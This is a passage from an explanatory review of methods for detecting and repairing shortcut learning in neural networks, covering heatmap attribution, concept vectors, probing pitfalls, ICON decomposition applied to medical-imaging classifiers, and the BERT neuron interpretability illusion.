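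- **False alarm.** They compared explanations of pictures containing the artifact from normal and reliant networks. High similarity is bad, because the normal network would look as if it relied on the artifact too.

### Heatmaps

The study covered four attribution methods. The simplest scores each pixel by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network.

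The researchers measured how alike two heatmaps look on a scale where 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| | Tag: gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Tag: Guided Backprop | Blur: gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Blur: Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
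| Known artifact (high is good) | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern (low is good) | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

Heatmaps of tagged pictures highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. They mostly failed to show reliance on the blur, even when the blur was in the picture. Guided Backprop looks best at showing a known tag, but its heatmaps also differed the least between reliant and normal networks.

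Because of these false alarms, a bright patch on a heatmap does not prove that a network relies on the tag. The researchers also compared normal networks' heatmaps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For dog photographs and the gradient method, the similarity was 0.76 for normal networks and 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag, even though adding the tag almost never changed a normal network's answer. The evidence for the horse tag is firmer because researchers also added and removed the tag.

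The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of ordinary pictures don't reveal when a network relies on an unknown tag. But by their own rule a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak, so the heatmaps of reliant and normal networks differed. An engineer with only one network can't make that comparison. Separately trained networks also tend to give somewhat different heatmaps, so a difference does not by itself indicate a shortcut.

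### Concept vectors and influential training pictures

The second kind of tool was TCAV, which fits a concept vector and measures how often a small step along it would raise a network's score for a class. For the hand X-rays, the researchers tested vectors for the planted artifacts and for six parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist.

TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not reliance on the blur. It also produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only for parts of the hand, they found no statistically significant difference between the scores of reliant and normal networks. The scores may still have differed, but an engineer who never thought to test for a tag would have seen no sign of the problem in them.

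A method called ACE tries to avoid this problem by cutting pictures into segments and using the segments as candidate concepts. In the researchers' trials, the cutting isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The third kind of tool ranks training pictures by their influence on the network's error for a given test picture. If a network relies on the tag, the most influential training pictures for a tagged X-ray should also have tags. This worked for all three artifacts, including the blur, but only if the investigator started with a picture containing the artifact and knew what to look for in the results. A common check on such rankings counts how many of the top pictures belong to the same class as the test picture. Networks that relied on an artifact did better on this check than normal ones, so it would have made them look more trustworthy.

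### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge networks that classified dog breeds. The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible artifacts. Participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, TCAV scores, influential training pictures, or only the network's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

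| What participants saw | Not warned: normal network | Not warned: reliant network | Warned: normal network | Warned: reliant network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the reliant network, with a median of 2.

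The explanations may still have had some effect on unwarned participants. Those who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave the reliant network a median rating one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions gave both a median of 4. But a median of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a hospital from using the network. A one-point difference is also small for this study, since warned participants who saw only predictions rated the reliant network one point higher than the normal one.

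### A classifier that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain evidence of an unknown shortcut, even if people can't see it. They also objected to the earlier similarity measures. The cause-for-concern measure hardly distinguished a useless method from an ideal one. It gave 0.996 to made-up heatmaps of pure noise and 0.991 to made-up heatmaps that perfectly exposed the shortcut.

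Their alternative is to train a classifier to predict from one explanation whether it came from a reliant or a normal network. They used two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes and three artifacts: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and faint noise over the whole picture. For each artifact, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks from different random starting points. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

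The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − *D*

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of reliant networks and those of normal ones. If the two sets of explanations have the same distribution, *D* is 0 and the classifier can only guess. If they never overlap, *D* is 1 and the classifier need never be wrong. In practice the loss was hard to estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues reported the classifier's accuracy instead, where 50% is chance. This also lets them compare different kinds of explanation on one scale.

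| Dataset and artifact | Heatmaps | Influential training pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could detect from a single heatmap whether the network was reliant on an artifact, even when the picture had no artifact and belonged to a class with no link to one. Its accuracy on these heatmaps was at least 98% for every artifact. The researchers saw nothing in them that a person could use.

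The two papers can both be right because they tested different things. The classifier was given explanations from 140 networks, each labelled reliant or normal, so it could learn faint differences between the two groups. The participants in the earlier study had no such examples. If reliance on a square slightly dims the heatmap along the edges of every shape, someone looking at one heatmap cannot know how bright the edges should be.

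The reply is also less relevant to the engineer's problem than its title suggests. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each artifact, so the one that detected reliance on squares learned from networks that relied on squares. Someone who could build that training set would already know about the artifact. Training the classifier on networks that rely on squares or stripes, then testing it on networks that rely on noise, would be more informative. The reliant and normal networks also learned from different pictures, so the classifier may have detected side effects of that difference rather than the reliance itself.

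### Searching medical data for artifacts

More recent work looks for patterns across many explanations instead of asking people to judge a few. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* applied several such methods to networks trained on skin photographs, images of the gut, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs). Some artifacts, such as rulers and plasters beside skin lesions, were already in the data. The researchers planted others, including a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp, extra brightness in chest X-rays, and static in one second of an ECG recording.

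At least one method exposed each artifact considered, but no method exposed them all. Grouping ordinary heatmaps, as SpRAy did for the horse photographs, picked out the black circle, which is always in the same place, but scattered the pictures with rulers, whose position varies. Grouping pictures by the relevance of the network's internal neurons brought the ruler pictures together and also exposed the extra brightness, which has no location. A search for unusual neurons missed the brightness. The planted static was in half of the recordings of one heart condition, so those recordings formed a large, ordinary-looking group rather than outliers. A method that describes the typical ways a network reaches an answer still separated them.

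This is a better result than heatmaps achieved with the blur, but the two tests differ. The researchers searched data that contained the artifacts, and they already knew what to look for.

Once someone has recognised an artifact, they need to find the other pictures that have it. The researchers' procedure, which extends a framework called Reveal2Revise, starts by fitting a concept vector to a few examples from a suspicious group. It ranks the remaining pictures by how far their activations lie along that vector, and an expert checks the top of the list and corrects the labels. The vector is then refitted to the corrected labels, which improves it, and the cycle repeats until the labels stop changing.

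The ranking can be very good, but its quality depends on which layer supplies the activations. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, average precision (where 1 is perfect) was 0.16 at an early layer of one network and 0.87 at a later layer. The highest-ranked pictures also included some with rulers or pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. However, these tests used existing artifact labels to fit the vectors, and a vector fitted to only a few examples might rank pictures worse.

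The labels can then help repair the network. One method, which needs no retraining, subtracts the artifact's direction from the activations only for pictures that seem to contain the artifact. The table shows its effect on ResNet-50 networks when the researchers added the artifact to test pictures of every class.

| Images and planted artifact | Accuracy without artifact, before repair | Accuracy with artifact, before repair | Accuracy with artifact, after repair |
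|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, black circle | 87% | 28% | 60% |
| Gut, timestamp | 97% | 60% | 92% |
| Chest, brightness | 81% | 42% | 76% |

This repair did not change accuracy on pictures without the artifact. Subtracting the direction from every picture is riskier. In another network, it sharply reduced accuracy on ordinary chest X-rays, probably because the direction also carried information about the disease.

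### How much labelling a repair needs

Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five repair methods under harsher conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 pictures, and the misleading cue matched the label in 98% of the pictures of at least one class. This left eight training pictures and two validation pictures in each of the rarest groups, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark in a dataset where most smiling faces had a bold one.

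Four of the methods need to know which pictures have the cue:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does worst.
- P-ClArC removes the cue's direction from the activations.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.

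The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters each picture just enough to change the network's answer, then has a teacher check whether the true class has changed. If the network now classifies a face as smiling only because its watermark is bolder, the teacher still labels it "not smiling", and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with that label.

Delzer and Bender ran the first four methods twice, once with correct labels for the cue and once with labels from SpRAy. The table shows the average accuracy across groups, with each group weighted equally, for two of the datasets. The second dataset contains images of ovarian follicles, in which size is a misleading sign of maturity.

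| Dataset and labels | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, correct labels | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiles, SpRAy labels | 51.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Follicles, correct labels | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Follicles, SpRAy labels | 72.5% | 76.1% | 73.5% | 78.3% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

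CFKD's figures are the same in both rows because it doesn't use these labels. It had the highest average in six of the nine dataset versions, but it made no difference in one version of a cancer dataset, where DFR did best. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers.

SpRAy's labels were often poor. In the smile dataset, SpRAy labeled 30 unsmiling faces as having the bold watermark, but only six did. For four of the nine dataset versions, the researchers could not get usable labels. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they tried many settings and drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps of the explanations. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have repeated their results.

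SpRAy also found patterns that nobody had planted. In the cancer dataset, it grouped pictures with a black bar across them, which occurred in only one class. In a dataset of blond and non-blond people, it grouped pictures by background colour instead of by gender, the intended cue. The researchers did not test whether the networks used these patterns. These results counted as failures in their experiment, but an engineer looking for unknown artifacts might have found either pattern useful.

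Even with correct labels, it was hard to tell which repair had worked. With two validation pictures in a group, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a poor repair can look perfect by luck. On the follicles, which had more pictures, the settings chosen for P-ClArC scored 76.6% on the test, while another version that ranked lower on the validation pictures scored 81.1%.

Labelling also takes more work when exceptions are rare. DFR used only 32 pictures in most of these datasets, but someone has to find them first. If eight of the 400 training pictures in a class are exceptions, a person checking in random order would have to look at about 356 on average to find all eight. A good ranking by concept vector would shorten the search, but producing one requires some examples.

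CFKD avoids this search. The teacher only has to say whether a face is smiling, not guess what the network relies on, which makes the job much easier than the task that participants failed in the 2022 study. But the experiment replaced human teachers with a second network trained on data without the misleading link, and a developer who had such data would have less need to repair the first network. A person doing the same job for 1,000 pictures, with four altered versions of each, would have to make about 4,000 judgements.

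## Planted marks on skin images: separating what is encoded from what is used

Concept vectors revealed planted hospital tags only when someone thought to test for them. A positive result can also be wrong, because a probe or concept vector may detect a mark that the network does not use. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trace many of these false positives to the auditing dataset. They propose a different measurement and test it on skin-cancer classifiers, using images with planted marks.

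### Why a probe can find an unused mark

Suppose a network learned to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, from pictures without marks. An investigator then audits it with pictures in which most melanomas have a mark and few harmless moles do. The network's activations differ between melanomas and moles because it was trained to tell them apart. A probe trained to find the mark can therefore be right most of the time by relying on the network's signal for melanoma. Its accuracy then comes from the link between mark and melanoma in the audit pictures.

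High accuracy does not rule this out, as Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a small example. Let *T* be 1 if a concept is present and 0 if not, and let *N* do the same for some other property. Compare two scores:

*s*₁ = *T*

*s*₂ = *T* + 0.5*N*

The score *s*₂ is at least 1 for inputs that have the concept and at most 0.5 for the rest, so both scores identify the concept perfectly. But only *s*₂ changes when *N* changes and *T* stays the same.

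Klein found the same problem in probes that read a language model's activations to tell whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the probes' training data, opinions of the food matched opinions of the service 90% of the time. In one model, rewriting only the comments about food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. The size of the shift depended on the probe, although the probes were about equally accurate. Klein also altered product reviews to link negative opinions with words like "I" and "my", a link that hardly exists in ordinary reviews. The probes responded to these words too. Balancing the training data mostly removed the effect, so the false reading came from the probes' data rather than from the language model.

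A probe may rely on the other property even when the concept's own signal already gives 100% accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for probes that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the other property also separates those examples, the probe gives it some weight because doing so widens the gap.

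In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted concept vectors without any examples of the concept. For instance, they trained a probe to detect horses, collected pictures without horses that it mistook for horses, and used those pictures as the "horse" examples for a second probe. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy on the real concept, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Some of the mistaken pictures may have shown things that look like the concept rather than things that tend to appear with it, but either way, a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what its vector represents.

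In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of examples without the concept could also substantially change what a concept vector meant in a melanoma task.

### ICON decomposition

Rane and colleagues' method, ICON (short for "Independent Canonical concepts"), predicts a layer's activations from the mark, the other listed concepts and the correct label together, whereas a probe predicts the mark from the activations. ICON then reports how much of the layer's variance each accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes a similar reversal for language models, on the grounds that a high probe score shows only that information is available, not how much it shapes the activations.

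The investigator starts with a table *H* of a layer's activations, with one row per picture, and a table *C* of the concepts in each picture, including the correct label. The investigator then rescales each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The first step, partial least squares, looks for a weighted mix of the activations and a weighted mix of the concepts that vary together as much as possible:

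maximise Cov(*Hu*, *Cv*), subject to ‖*u*‖ = ‖*v*‖ = 1

The lists *u* and *v* hold the weights. ICON subtracts from each table the part that its own mix accounts for, then repeats the search on what is left. It stops when a new pair would account for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. The mixes of activations, or components, are uncorrelated, so their variances can be added without double counting.

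The second step divides each component's variance among the concepts. ICON adds the concepts to a regression one at a time, in decreasing order of the size of their weights in *v*. Each concept gets credit only for the additional variance it explains, so the first concept gets credit for all the explained variance it shares with the others.

The third step adds up the credit over all the components:

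share of concept *k* = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² *A*ᵢₖ / Var(*H*)

Here *A*ᵢₖ is the variance that concept *k* adds in component *i*, and γᵢ measures how strongly the individual activations follow that component. The shares and the remainder, which is the variance that no concept explains, add up to 1 in every layer, so an investigator can compare layers of different sizes.

The arithmetic is simplest for a network's final melanoma score, which is a single number and so has only one component. Suppose the mark and melanoma have a correlation of 0.6 in the auditing pictures, and a network that ignores the mark computes

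score = 0.8 × melanoma + noise

where every quantity except the noise has standard deviation 1. The score's correlation is 0.8 with melanoma and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with the mark. Taken alone, the mark seems to explain 0.48² = 23% of the score's variance. ICON enters melanoma first and credits it with 0.8² = 64%. The mark adds nothing to that, so its share is 0 and the remainder is 36%.

The table compares this network with two that do use the mark.

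| Weight on melanoma | Weight on mark | Mark taken alone | ICON: melanoma | ICON: mark | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 23% | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 49% | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 55% | 10% | 55% | 35% |

Between the second and third networks, the weight on the mark rises only from 0.4 to 0.5, but its share rises from 10% to 55%. The data don't determine how to divide the variance that two correlated concepts share, so any method needs a rule for dividing it. Rane and colleagues chose theirs to reduce false alarms, but as a result ICON can greatly understate the influence of a mark that the network uses slightly less than the real signs of disease.

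### A simulation with known answers

To test ICON against known answers, Rane and colleagues generated simple pictures of shapes whose position, colour and brightness they controlled. They used 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the pictures. The other 85 could not influence a network that saw only the pictures, but 60 of them correlated with one of the 15. The researchers trained 90 networks to predict a yes-or-no outcome, then gave each auditing method 500 pictures and 30 of the concepts.

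They obtained the true importance of a concept *z* by intervening in the program that generated the pictures. They set *z* to each of its values in turn and measured how much the layer's average activations changed:

true importance = Var(E[*H* | do(*z*)]) / Var(*H*)

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of selecting pictures that happen to have it. The researchers scaled each method's scores to add up to 1 and defined its error as half the sum of the absolute differences from the true scores. If the true scores are 0.6 for one concept and 0.4 for another, a method that gives 0.4 and 0.6 has an error of 0.2.

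| Layer | ICON | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Final score | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The best alternative in the first row was the variance each concept explains by itself. In the other two rows, it was the drop in explained variance when one concept is left out of a regression on all of them. That method needed about 5,000 pictures to match ICON in the second-to-last layer, while ICON's error levelled off at about 250 pictures.

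Most of ICON's advantage came from rejecting irrelevant concepts. When an irrelevant concept's correlation with a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, its linear probe score grew 8- to 12-fold, while its ICON score barely changed. But with an error of 0.34, ICON still misplaced about a third of the importance. The simulation also favored ICON because the correlated concepts had no effect of their own, so its rule of giving shared variance to a stronger concept was usually right. Part of the probes' error also reflects a difference in scale, because their scores do not measure shares of variance.

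### Planting a microscope mark

For the skin experiment, Rane and colleagues used ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 close-up pictures of skin conditions. They removed the 795 pictures that already showed the edge of a microscope lens. They then trained ten networks, each with an artificial lens mark pasted onto a different percentage of the melanoma pictures, from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points.

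They measured each network's reliance on the mark by testing it on pictures with and without the planted marks. The marks raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for the 10% network and by 7.0 points for the 90% network. These gains look small because they are averaged over nine classes and only melanoma pictures had marks. For the 90% network, the 7-point gain means that the share of melanomas it recognised rose by roughly 60 percentage points when the marks were present.

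The researchers then audited all ten networks on the same pictures, in which 10% of the melanomas had the mark. The mark's share of the final scores, as measured by ICON, rose from about 0% for the clean network to 43% for the most contaminated one. These percentages exclude the unexplained variance, which made up about 42% of the variance in the final scores for the 40% network and about 55% for the clean one.

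To test for false alarms, the researchers audited the clean network on nine sets of pictures, with the correlation between mark and melanoma rising from 0.30 to 0.94 across the sets. The network was the same each time, so a measure of what it had learned should not have changed. ICON's share for the mark stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12% of the total for all the concepts and classes. Concept vectors also gave the mark high scores, which fluctuated as the correlation rose.

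Some methods can also confuse one mark with another. The researchers tested this on the 40% network, which relied on the lens mark, by adding a timestamp to some of the marked auditing pictures. No network had seen a timestamp in training. ICON again scored the timestamp below 1%, while the probe's score rose with the correlation between the two marks. The score from one kind of concept vector varied from 0.5% to 11% across sets of pictures.

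A network cannot learn to rely on a mark it has never seen, so Rane and colleagues assumed that the right answer in these tests was zero. But the clean network might still react to a lens mark, which covers part of the picture and could shift the network's scores by accident. Running that network on the same pictures with and without the mark would have shown whether the mark had this effect. ICON's rule would also tend to hide a small reaction, because it would assign most of the mark's variance to melanoma. The low scores are convincing mainly because ICON's share did rise for the networks that relied on the mark.

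Probes still have some use here. Before rescaling, the probe's score was also higher for the contaminated networks than for the clean one, with most of the rise between 0% and 10% contamination. But the score rises even when only the auditing pictures change, so an investigator with a single network could not tell whether a high score came from the network or from the pictures.

### The mark's path through the layers

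ICON's common scale lets an investigator follow a concept from input to output. This is difficult with concept vectors because, as Nicolson and colleagues show, vectors for the same concept in two different layers generally affect the output differently.

Rane and colleagues compared the clean network with the 40% network on the same auditing pictures. The mark had a visible share in the early layers of both, as expected, because those layers process whatever is in the picture. Both networks therefore encoded the mark, but only the 40% network carried it through to its output. In that network the mark's share remained large all the way to the final scores, while in the clean network it disappeared from the fourth layer before the output onwards.

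The evidence is strongest for the final scores, because they determine what the network will predict. In the hidden layers, the listed concepts and classes together explained about a fifth of the variance or less, so the comparison leaves out most of what those layers encoded.

### Binge drinking and brain age

Medical networks often encode a patient's age, sex and race, but *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) points out that they may not use this information to make predictions. Rane and colleagues used ICON to test whether two networks trained on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study, relied on such information. They supplied 30 concepts, including income, blood pressure, mental health and scanner position.

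The first network distinguished people who binge-drank at least weekly from people who never did with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the network's final score to sex, more than to any other concept, and almost none to binge drinking once sex was accounted for. A linear probe also gave sex a high score, but it gave high scores to binge drinking, body mass index and past addiction too, so its results didn't show whether the network had found a real sign of drinking.

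A simple calculation supports ICON's interpretation. The correlation between sex and binge drinking in these data was about 0.23. If the sample was split about evenly by sex and by drinking group, guessing from sex alone would be right (1 + 0.23)/2 = 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than the network.

To test the finding, the researchers retrained the network on a sample of the same size in which sex and drinking were unrelated. Its accuracy fell to 53.3%, so about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing had depended on the correlation. A network with a different design also relied on sex, which accounted for about 46% of the variance in its final score. The link between sex and drinking probably exists outside the dataset too, so the original network might do equally well on new volunteers. Sex is still a shortcut, because the researchers were looking for a sign of drinking in the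 brain.

The second network estimated people's ages, with an average error of 2.89 years. Some researchers hope the brain-age gap, the difference between estimated and actual age, reveals disease. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the estimates to actual age and less than 1% to the other listed concepts together, and left about 22% unattributed. The probe gave high scores to several concepts that vary with age, above all employment status.

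Rane and colleagues tested the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, which made eight distinct concepts in total, in two ways. First, they selected a group of people in which a concept no longer correlated with age, and compared the network's error on that group with its error on a matched group in which the correlation remained. A network that used the concept as a stand-in for age should do worse on the first group. Second, they tested whether the network's estimates still depended on the concept once age and the other seven concepts were known.

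| Concept | ICON rank | Probe rank | Change in error (years) | Dependence detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 1 | – | not testable | yes |
| Reaction time | 2 | 3 | +0.010 | yes |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 3 | – | −0.031 | yes |
| Scanner table position | 4 | – | −0.069 | no |
| Blood pressure | 5 | 5 | +0.038 | no |
| Household income | – | 4 | +0.024 | no |
| Sex | – | 2 | −0.002 | no |
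| Employment status | – | 1 | not testable | no |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant. The second check detected a dependence on the three concepts that ICON ranked highest and no others, although blood pressure only just missed the threshold. The first check could not be run for employment status, the probe's leading candidate, because the youngest groups contained no retired people. The evidence against employment status therefore comes only from the second check.

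The 22% remainder is harder to interpret. It could come from a concept that nobody listed or from a listed concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. ICON cannot detect nonlinear encoding, so it does not distinguish between the two. Some remainder is also inevitable, because a network that misjudges ages by almost three years gives estimates that vary for reasons other than age. That variation makes up the brain-age gap, and the 30 concepts explain very little of it. They are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the gap, at least linearly, but this does not show that the gap reflects disease.

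### Shares of variance and interventions

A planted mark could account for little of a hidden layer's variance and still have a large effect on the diagnosis. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on lists of zeros and ones to report the value of one entry and whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both tasks perfectly, but the easy answer took up far more of the variance in the layer before the output. By shifting the activations along the direction for either answer, the researchers could reverse that answer without changing the other. The hard answer needed a smaller shift, even though it took up less of the variance.

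ICON does not change anything in the network, and Rane and colleagues recommend following it up with targeted tests. The obvious test is to remove a direction and see whether the answers change, but the result depends on which direction is removed. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing directions that mattered only to the probe changed about 6% of the language model's answers, compared with up to 27% for directions that mattered to both the probe and the model.

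Correlations in the auditing data can mislead removal tests as well. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect number words in sentences and made sure it did not use sentence length. They trained probes for length on sentences in which length and number words were correlated, and removed the probes' directions one by one. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance because the probes had also picked up the signal for number words. Someone who saw only the drop in accuracy would have concluded that the classifier relied on length.

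One remedy is to break the correlation before removing any directions. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, studied classifiers built on the features of six medical image models. Removing the directions for age and sex made the classifiers worse at detecting disease in all 12 settings. This could mean that they used age as a shortcut, or that ageing and disease change the image in similar ways, as ageing and glaucoma do in the eye. To distinguish these explanations, Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of similar age, retrained the classifiers on these pairs and removed the directions again. Removal should still make detection worse if ageing and disease look alike, but not if the classifiers had only used age as a shortcut, because age no longer helps predict disease in the matched pairs.

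Before matching, removal lowered the AUC by as much as 0.09 in one set of eye photographs. Sharma detected no loss among 79 matched pairs, which points to a shortcut. In some other settings, a small loss remained after matching by age and disappeared only when the pairs were also matched by sex. An investigator who matched by age alone would have mistaken a shortcut through sex for a real sign of disease.

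## A BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the test sentences

A probe can respond to a correlation in the auditing pictures rather than anything the network uses, and a person who names a neuron by looking at examples can make the same mistake. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happened with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

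BERT's final layer represents each sentence as a list of 768 activations, and the researchers treated each position in the list as a neuron. They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model and read the ones that activated neuron 221 most. These were about the meanings of songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles.

The researchers then tested the same model on sentences from Wikipedia. The top sentences began with dates and reported events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. The model was the same each time, so the change came from the test sentences. Because of a quirk in the Quora questions, someone who had used only that dataset might have concluded that BERT had learned a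 song detector from a quirk in its training data.

### Random directions seem meaningful too

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four corpora: the Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences and the novels. For a given neuron and corpus, they took the ten sentences with the highest activation. They did the same for random directions, which are sums of all 768 neurons with random weights. They also drew random sets of ten sentences. Two annotators looked at each set for a shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were random or top-activating.

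| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Patterns were as common for random directions as for neurons, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that BERT devotes a neuron to a concept. The patterns were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora.

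The samples were small. The counts for the separate corpora add up to 25 sets for neurons, so 25 is the total across all corpora rather than the number in each. The study could have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions, but the gap between either of them and random sentences is much too large to be due to chance.

### Why every direction seems to mean something

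A linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from BERT's activations, much as networks can identify which collection an image came from. The corpora therefore occupy largely separate regions of activation space. Within each region, sentences with similar activations tend to be alike.

Suppose a model had only two neurons, and each corpus contained two groups of similar sentences:

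| Corpus | Group | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | Meanings of songs | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Quora | Exam questions | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Wikipedia | Dated events | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | Census figures | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Neuron 1 is highest for songs on Quora and for dated events on Wikipedia. Neuron 2 is highest for exam questions on Quora and for census figures on Wikipedia. Adding the two neurons gives a new direction that also has a clear top group in each corpus, with exam questions (0.9) highest on Quora and census figures (0.0) highest on Wikipedia. Some group always lies furthest along any direction, and because the sentences in a group resemble each other, the top ten sentences look like examples of a concept.

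Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by measuring whether the top ten sentences were as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the full activation space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.026 for directions with patterns and 0.010 for those without. The difference was statistically significant overall, but not for either Wikipedia corpus alone.

A few unusual sentences also recurred across neurons. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the patterns persisted when the researchers left such sentences out. The annotators' imagination also contributed to the patterns they reported, since one annotator found almost three times as many per direction as another.

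### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction along which it becomes steadily more common, whatever the starting point. If mathematics were a global concept, moving along its direction from a Quora question or from a line in a novel would lead to more mathematical sentences.
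- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but the direction works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A **local concept** is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which they become steadily more common.

All three can produce a pattern in the top ten sentences, so the researchers looked at whole corpora. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, split it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. They did this for every neuron and 915 common words. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% when the groups were in random order. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four corpora.

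That is still far more than the 0.06% or so of pairs that would agree in all four corpora if the trends in different corpora were unrelated. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions, mostly for very common words such as "is", "can" and "she". The test probably misses others, because a chance reversal between two groups in one corpus is enough to disqualify a pair.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out another problem with reading only the top examples. Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and the auditing dataset has pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The labels "pet" and "animal" both fit all three pictures that activate the neuron, so those pictures alone can't show which label is better. "Animal" also fits the three pictures that don't activate it. Dividing the number of pictures with both the label and the activation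 by the number with either gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 0.5. Of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, only five reliably fell when a label became too narrow or too broad.

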